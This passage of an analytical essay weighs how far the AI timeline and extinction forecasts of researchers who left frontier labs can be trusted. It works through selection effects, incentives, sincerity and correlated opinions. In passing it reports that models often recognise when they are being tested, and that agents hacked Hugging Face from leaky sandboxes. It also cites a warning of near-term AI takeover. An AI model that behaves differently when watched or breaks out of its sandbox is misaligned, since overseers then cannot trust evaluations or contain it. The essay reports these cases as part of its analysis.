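In the same interview he said that the published test results for Llama 4, Meta's April 2025 language model, "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. He is not known to have said this publicly while he worked at Meta. Like Kokotajlo, he published his forecast before he left and made his sharpest accusation afterwards.

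LeCun's accusation only confirmed what was already public, though, since outsiders had noticed the problem almost as soon as Llama 4 came out. He also says he has had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

### What LeCun says in 2026

LeCun's criticism of language models has varied since he left. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that it was "complete BS" to count on them reaching human-level intelligence. In June, according to Observer, he said that building better ones could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". The two claims imply rather different forecasts, because the second allows that the labs may still get there with language models, only slowly.

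He has not given a precise date for human-level AI, but in June he said "it's not going to happen next year" and mocked the idea of "a country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for powerful AI.

LeCun's view of AI risk has not changed since 2024, despite a year of incidents that alarmed many others. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him as saying that the agents that hacked Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", inside sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called Amodei "deluded". Leaving Meta probably did little to free him to make such criticisms, since he had accused the heads of rival labs of fear-mongering in 2023, while he still worked there.

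LeCun attributes the warnings to selection. He told Forlini that people who work in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. Some of those who have issued warnings do have ties to effective altruism, but Robinson arrived at OpenAI sceptical of the doomsayers. LeCun himself now runs a company whose value depends on his being right about language models.

### Karpathy's decade

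Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left it for the second time in February 2024 and started a company that combines AI with education. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away, and Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that many companies were exaggerating what AI agents could do. His standard for an agent was demanding, and Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that people should think of one as "almost like an employee or an intern".

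Many people saw Karpathy's October 2025 forecast that AGI was a decade away as sceptical, and by the standards of the labs it was. But it is at the far end of the range that Hassabis gave three months later. Karpathy wrote that he was more pessimistic than the AI crowd in San Francisco and more optimistic than people who dismiss the technology.

Karpathy's opinion of agents then changed quickly. In October 2025 he had said that "they just don't work". In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80 per cent of his programming by hand in November but left about 80 per cent to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He thought the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence that December, though he still warned programmers to watch them closely.

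In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pretraining team to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to The Decoder. In October 2026 he wrote that "a small sliver of professionals are experiencing the vertigo of the curve going vertical". Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* gives his estimate of the group's size. These later remarks don't give a new date for AGI, but they sound very different from the earlier October interview.

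Karpathy's case is weak evidence that doubts about near-term AGI drive people out of labs, because he gave his forecast 20 months after leaving OpenAI and has said nothing that connects it with his reasons for leaving. It is better evidence that enthusiasm affects who joins, since he joined Anthropic after becoming more impressed with its products. Anthropic's money can't explain that enthusiasm, because he changed his mind about agents four months before he joined.

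### Doubting the method without expecting a long wait

Many people who doubt that current methods are enough for AGI do not expect a long delay. One of them is Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he sees "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, but thinks it still needs major advances in continuous learning, long-term planning, memory and consistency.

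Four other researchers who left frontier labs show a similar mixture. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, worked at Google until November 2024 and then co-founded Ndea to pursue a different approach. While at Google, he said that the industry's focus on language models had set back AGI by five to ten years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeats this remark, which estimates lost time but gives no arrival date. In 2025, Chollet said he had cut his own forecast from about ten years to about five.

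Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. When he left, he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI, which doesn't suggest he thought its approach was wrong. Eighteen months later he told Dwarkesh Patel that scaling up existing methods would no longer be enough, and that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Richard Sutton in 2025. They argued that learning from human data was reaching its limits and that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, which they thought would lead to superhuman abilities. Silver was still at DeepMind then, and left in early 2026 to build a company around the idea. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left OpenAI at about the same time,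 saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do there.

| Person | Left | Public doubt about the method before leaving | Date for AGI or something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Meta, late 2025 | Yes, for years | Many years, if not a decade (2024) |
| Chollet | Google, 2024 | Yes | About five years (2025), down from ten |
| Silver | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Yes | None in the essay |
| Tworek | OpenAI, 2026 | Not known | Not part of his stated reasons |
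| Karpathy | OpenAI, 2024 | Not known | About a decade (2025) |
| Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | Not known | 5 to 20 years (2025) |

LeCun, Chollet and Silver publicly doubted the method before they left, which is the order expected from exit selection. The evidence on timelines is much thinner. Karpathy and Sutskever gave their later dates only after leaving OpenAI. They may have held back while they were there, but given how long they waited, it is at least as likely that they changed their minds. Nobody in the table is known to have resigned mainly because they thought AGI was far away.

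### Money and resources

Someone who starts an AI company gains by persuading investors that the big labs' method has limits. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun had opened fundraising talks at about that valuation within a month of announcing he would leave Meta.

LeCun's incentive can't explain what he said in 2024, when he had no company to promote. It may explain why his wording has become blunter, and it gives him a reason not to change his mind now. The funding is weak evidence of whether he is right. Brown University's account of his talk suggests that investors "seem to be coming around" to his view, but a venture investor can back an approach that will probably fail if the potential payoff is large enough. The forecaster FutureSearch ranked his company,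 AMI, last on every measure among new companies founded by people from big labs, though the ranking's author says this may be mainly because he believes in language models.

Investors in a founder's new lab want to hear that the big labs are stuck, but they also want to hear that the alternative will arrive before the money runs out. LeCun told the Financial Times that early versions of his systems should be ready within a year, with full-scale ones a few years after that. According to FutureSearch, he has indicated that AMI may have no product for about five years. A founder therefore has a strong incentive to doubt the big labs' method but little incentive to predict that AGI is decades away. That would produce the pattern in the table even if founders actually expected AGI later than they say.

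The other objection is that these people left for resources. Observer reports that LeCun left partly because he realised he could raise enough money outside, and Tworek's stated reason also seems to be about resources. But labs give resources to the methods their leaders believe in, so a researcher who can't get computing power for an unfashionable idea has in effect lost an argument about strategy. The same goes for Aschenbrenner's complaint about the computing power OpenAI had promised to safety research, and if his complaint counts as dissent, LeCun's should too.

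Resources can't fully explain LeCun's departure, because he also objected to his new boss, Alexandr Wang, and to the new recruits' opinions. No one can know whether he would have stayed at Meta with a larger budget and a different boss.

### Why nobody can count the two sides

A tally of famous names would show more alarmed leavers than doubtful ones, but it would be nearly worthless as evidence because labs seem to employ few doubters. Voss describes a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Many of those doubters would never apply to a company founded on the opposite assumption. If Anthropic's staff left at the same rate whatever they believed, roughly ten people who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would leave for every one who didn't.

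Departing researchers who expect AGI later also get less publicity, which makes them seem even rarer. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone has an urgent reason to tell the public, while one who thinks language models will level off can just take another job. Reporters will cover that departure, if at all, as business news. LeCun gets attention because he was already famous.

In the earlier invented example, the public heard from 5 per cent of alarmed leavers and 0.5 per cent of calm ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 leavers are alarmed and 90 are doubters, the same shares as among those who stay. If doubters speak publicly at the same rate as calm leavers, the public would hear from about ten alarmed people and, more often than not, no doubters, even though the lab had selected against neither group.

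People also move between the categories. Karpathy would have counted as a doubter in October 2025, but a year later he was at Anthropic describing a vertical curve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most groups had also expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, so the number of doubters has probably been falling. People can also be miscategorised. Voss's headline moves Kokotajlo's date for AGI to 2034, which would place him with the sceptics, but Kokotajlo's own median that January was the end of 2030.

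A lab could measure selection in both directions if it knew what staff thought before they left. SignalFire's estimate of Anthropic's retention implies that about 11 per cent of staff leave each year. At that rate, about 13 of the roughly 120 doubters in the August poll would leave by August 2027, along with about 130 of the other 1,214. If doubters left at twice the normal rate, about 25 would go. Chance would usually move the figure of 13 by only three or four, so the difference would be visible. The same calculation would work for the most alarmed staff if the poll had asked about risk.

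This would require a record of who gave each answer. Employees who knew that might hide their doubts or alarm in a poll run by their employer. An outside survey firm could hold the names and give the lab only the totals, but staff would have to trust it to do so.

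## How far to discount a former employee's forecast

Until a lab keeps such records, outsiders can only guess how much the former staff they hear from differ from everyone else who worked there. An example with invented numbers shows which guesses matter most.

### A lab of 1,000 people

Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 staff have short timelines, 700 have medium ones and 100 have long ones. Over a year, some staff leave, and some leavers and some stayers talk publicly about their timelines.

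| | Short timelines | Middle | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 200 | 700 | 100 |
| Leave during the year | 30 (15%) | 70 (10%) | 20 (20%) |
| Leavers who speak publicly | 12 (40%) | 7 (10%) | 6 (30%) |
| Stayers who speak publicly | 17 (10%) | 126 (20%) | 16 (20%) |

At the start, 20 per cent of the lab's employees had short timelines. The share is 25 per cent among all those who left and 19 per cent among those who stayed. The gap looks much larger to the public, which hears from 25 former employees, 12 of whom (48 per cent) have short timelines, and from 159 current employees, 17 of whom (about 11 per cent) do. Anyone comparing these two groups would conclude that the lab is losing the people who expect AGI soon.

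If 10 per cent of each group leaves, then 20, 70 and 10 people go, and 8, 7 and 3 of them speak. People with short timelines still make up 44 per cent of the former staff whom the public hears. If the original 30, 70 and 20 people leave but are all equally likely to speak, that share drops to 25 per cent. In this lab, differences in who speaks distort the picture far more than differences in who leaves.

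The reason is easier to see in odds. Among former staff who speak, the odds of having a short timeline are 12 to 13, which is the product of three ratios:

$$\frac{12}{13} \approx \frac{200}{800} \times \frac{0.15}{0.1125} \times \frac{0.40}{0.144}$$

In the whole lab, the odds that someone has short timelines are 200 to 800. People with short timelines are 1.33 times as likely as their colleagues to leave, and 2.77 times as likely as other leavers to speak. Someone who knew both ratios could divide the odds among the former employees who speak by each of them, and so work out the share of the whole lab with short timelines. An outsider who doesn't know the ratios can learn rather little from the fact that 48 per cent of those who speak have short timelines. The share in the whole lab would also be 48 per cent if the two ratios multiplied to 1, but about 8 per cent if they multiplied to 10.

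Who leaves can matter just as much when a lab loses a large part of one group. If 45 per cent of the people with short timelines left, and all leavers were equally likely to speak, people with short timelines would make up half of the former employees who spoke. A loss that large is plausible for a single team, since OpenAI's AGI safety group lost nearly half its members in 2024 by Kokotajlo's count.

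Two of the invented rates are unrealistic. Far fewer than one leaver in five speaks out. Cutting all three speaking rates by the same factor would leave the shares unchanged, but there would be only two or three speakers a year, so chance would decide much of what the public hears. The 10 per cent rate for current staff with short timelines is too low, because lab leaders announce short timelines themselves. It is more realistic for risk estimates. At 20 per cent, people with short timelines would make up 19 per cent of the current staff heard, almost exactly their real share of current staff.

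Researchers have measured how many staff hold a view, but not the other figures this calculation needs. For example, the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #191* that 58 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. Nobody has published how often people with each view leave, or how often they speak publicly before and after leaving. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi says he thinks most interviews about extinction feature former staff because cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current staff from speaking, especially at Anthropic. He gives no counts, and the best-known current staff to speak about extinction, Hubinger and Marks, work at Anthropic.

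### What giving up money proves

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested, and Zvi's *AI #195* lists a pledge to donate his equity among the news of November 2026. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already earned their stock. People find Coxon more convincing because of this, and they are right about his sincerity.

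Suppose one in five people who believe their lab is endangering everyone would give up a fortune to say so, compared with one in a hundred who don't believe it. Giving up the money then multiplies the odds that the person is sincere by 20. But a researcher who sincerely expects AGI by 2028 is equally likely to give up the money whether that forecast is right or wrong, so the sacrifice isn't evidence that the forecast is right.

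People sometimes make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings advertising the date on which the radio preacher Harold Camping had predicted the world would end. Fitzpatrick was plainly sincere. Lab researchers have far better evidence than Camping had, but we know that from examining the evidence, not from how much they gave up.

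Public argument tends to overlook the possibility that a former employee's warning is "sincere but simply wrong", as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor put it in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* They observe that after Coxon resigned, most people either accepted that extinction was a real and imminent risk or dismissed the warnings as hype or a scheme to win favourable regulation. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. This is only an anecdote about an unnamed engineer, but if it is accurate, the forecast was off by years.

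Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an agreement to keep his equity likewise removes the suspicion that his 70 per cent forecast was a sales pitch, but the other reasons to discount it remain.

A person's sincerity is much better evidence for what they witnessed than for what they predict. If Coxon is honest and remembers correctly, then senior colleagues do admit their fears in private, as he claims, but his forecast for the end of the decade could still be wrong.

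### Reports of events and forecasts

Coxon made both kinds of claim in a single interview with Axios. When he said that models knowing when people are testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", he was describing what he saw at work. He also said that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", a prediction that an economist or a historian of industrial accidents might judge as well as he can.

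Reports of events can be checked as a court would check them, by asking whether the person was there, whether a document or another witness supports them, and whether the company denies the specific claim or only the general impression. Coxon's remark about testing does well on these checks because Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had written much the same under his own name. Yann LeCun's remark that Meta "fudged" the Llama 4 results is weaker testimony because it was probably second-hand.

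In his resignation from Google, which Zvi quotes, Robert O'Callahan wrote that his DeepMind team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and that he quit because AI is already progressing too fast. He is an excellent source on what his team was building, but his view that AI is progressing too fast is an opinion that readers can test against public evidence.

A forecast needs an argument that others can examine and, ideally, a record of earlier forecasts. Confidentiality often prevents former employees from giving their whole argument, which makes the record more important. Kokotajlo has such a record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, he and Lifland compared their scenario with what had happened since. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75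 per cent. A development they had placed a year ahead would take around 18 months at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The forecasters graded their own work but, to their credit, they mention and reject a different way of averaging that would have given a more flattering 75 per cent even in February. The larger limitation is that the scenario's dramatic claims, about AI taking over AI research and then becoming superintelligent, concern 2027. Accurately predicting benchmark scores and spending is only some evidence of being able to predict those events.

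People close to the labs seem to forecast near-term AI progress better than most. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever the company heads promised within six months would take six to 18 months. That discount is small, and it applies to company heads, who have more reason to exaggerate than someone who has resigned.

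One missed date should not destroy a forecaster's credibility. Suppose one person gives an even chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and a more cautious person gives 10 per cent. If 2028 begins without AGI, the result favours the cautious forecaster by only $0.9/0.5$, or 1.8 to one. If AGI does arrive by then, the result favours the bolder one by $0.5/0.1$, or five to one. Zvi makes the same point in *AI #194* about people who warn that AI could transform the world in 2027. If it doesn't, he thinks they should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others put Clinton at 99 per cent.

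### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The strictest view is that estimates of extinction risk deserve no weight, whoever makes them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters of extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability. An insurer can point to thousands of past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction or anything close to one. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory covers superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely among the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or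 more, while another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

A good record elsewhere doesn't solve the problem, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, because scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate rare events. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecaster's probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is identical except that he never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. The number is that large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 80,000 would be enough, which is still many more than anyone has answered.

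This part of the argument concerns very small probabilities, though. It explains why nobody can tell whether a forecaster who says 1 per cent is more accurate than one who says one in a million. Kokotajlo's 70 per cent forecast is instead hard to judge because no past events resemble the one he is forecasting.

They also suspect that selection inflates the estimates. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. If they're right, the selection happens when people enter the field, so comparing leavers with their colleagues can't reveal it.

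Their claim about special knowledge sounds broader when quoted alone, but it was about the tournament's forecasters and extinction, not former lab staff or timelines. They accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably do so again. When they reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they were not accusing anyone of trying to mislead, and that quantifying forecasts is generally good.

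A former employee may well have special knowledge about timelines, perhaps from seeing an unreleased model or the results of a training run. The tournament's results also suggest that expertise helped. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to four AI results that later occurred, while superforecasters had given 9.7 per cent. Neither group did well, though, and experts gave an AI only an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, while superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent.

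The best way to discount a forecast of extinction is to break it into parts. Suppose a former employee puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 80 per cent, the chance that its developers then lose control at 40 per cent, and the chance that this kills everyone at 30 per cent. The product is 9.6 per cent. Working at a lab provides real evidence about the first estimate, and some about the second, because staff see how often current models deceive people and how well the available controls work. It provides very little about the third, which depends on biology, food supplies, armed forces and much else. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* cites a similar criticism from Marcus, that most alarmed insiders know little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. A reader who accepted the first two estimates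 but put the third at 5 per cent would end up at 1.6 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that multiplying several estimates gives a result only as reliable as the least reliable of them. But policymakers still have to make decisions. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn accepts that subjective expert judgement may be the best evidence they have, and urges them to ask experts for more than a probability. Breaking the estimate into factors gives them some of that, because it shows which factor people disagree about.

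Another reply is that putting numbers on beliefs lets others score their accuracy. This argument appears in a summary posted under *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus to the 2024 essay. Scoring works for forecasts of AI progress but has so far failed for forecasts of extinction, so the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions that had come due showed no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so being right about benchmarks did not identify the people to trust about catastrophe.

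### Ten leavers from one team

Agreement among former staff is stronger evidence if they formed their views independently. If ten people independently judge a lab to be reckless, and each judgement is twice as likely if the lab is reckless as if it isn't, together they multiply the odds that it is reckless by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. If nine of them formed their opinion by listening to the tenth, they multiply the odds by only 2.

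Most real cases lie somewhere in between. When the errors in $n$ people's estimates have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is worth as much as this many independent estimates:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If ten people from the same team make forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, their forecasts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 5. Adding another ten people from the team would hardly help at a correlation of 0.5, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed 2.

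Members of one team have many reasons to make the same mistakes. The same manager hired them, perhaps because they had similar concerns. They read the same internal results and discussed them together, and they may have left because of the same event. Two former employees can also share evidence long after they leave. Zvi writes that many people shortened their timelines after METR published a report on AI speeding up AI research in November 2026. Kokotajlo moved his baseline for runaway AI progress to 2027, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Zvi thought people were updating too much. Whether or not he is right, the alarm of these two former OpenAI researchers adds little evidence beyond the report they were both reacting to.

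Coming from the same team is less of a problem when former employees report events than when they make forecasts. If ten people each watched a manager cancel a safety test, they are ten witnesses to the cancellation, even if they are close friends who all dislike the manager. Being from the same team would still matter if most of them had only heard about the cancellation.

Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters differ. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Agreement between people from different labs and professions therefore deserves more weight, especially when they left for different reasons. David Robinson worries less about extinction than most critics of OpenAI, so his support for their complaints about its safety culture adds more than support from another member of Kokotajlo's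 team would.

### Questions to ask

A reader who meets a new warning from a former employee can ask:

- What exactly would have to happen, and by when? Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters commit to an objective measure and a deadline. He admits that waiting for the deadline is "not wholly satisfactory" if the prediction is everyone's death. Tetlock's newer project asks AI forecasters about smaller disasters as well, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, which people would be around to count. A leaver who puts extinction at 50 per cent should be able to say what they expect on that scale by 2028.
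- Did the person see this, hear about it or work it out? Only the last of these is a forecast.
- What did they say before they left, and before they joined? A date that they published years earlier owes nothing to their new freedom.
- What do they gain now if people believe them? They may have left one employer who profits from short timelines and started a fund or a nonprofit that also does.
- How many people could have said the same thing and didn't? Five critics from a team of eight mean something very different from five out of several thousand.
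- Has everyone else moved too? Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact within nine months. If a leaver's views shifted by about as much over the same period, the news probably explains it better than the resignation does.
- What result would change their mind? Kokotajlo and Lifland published enough dated predictions for anyone to see their scenario running late. A leaver who can't name any such result is asking people to trust them, and their time at a lab is a better reason to do that about the lab than about the future.
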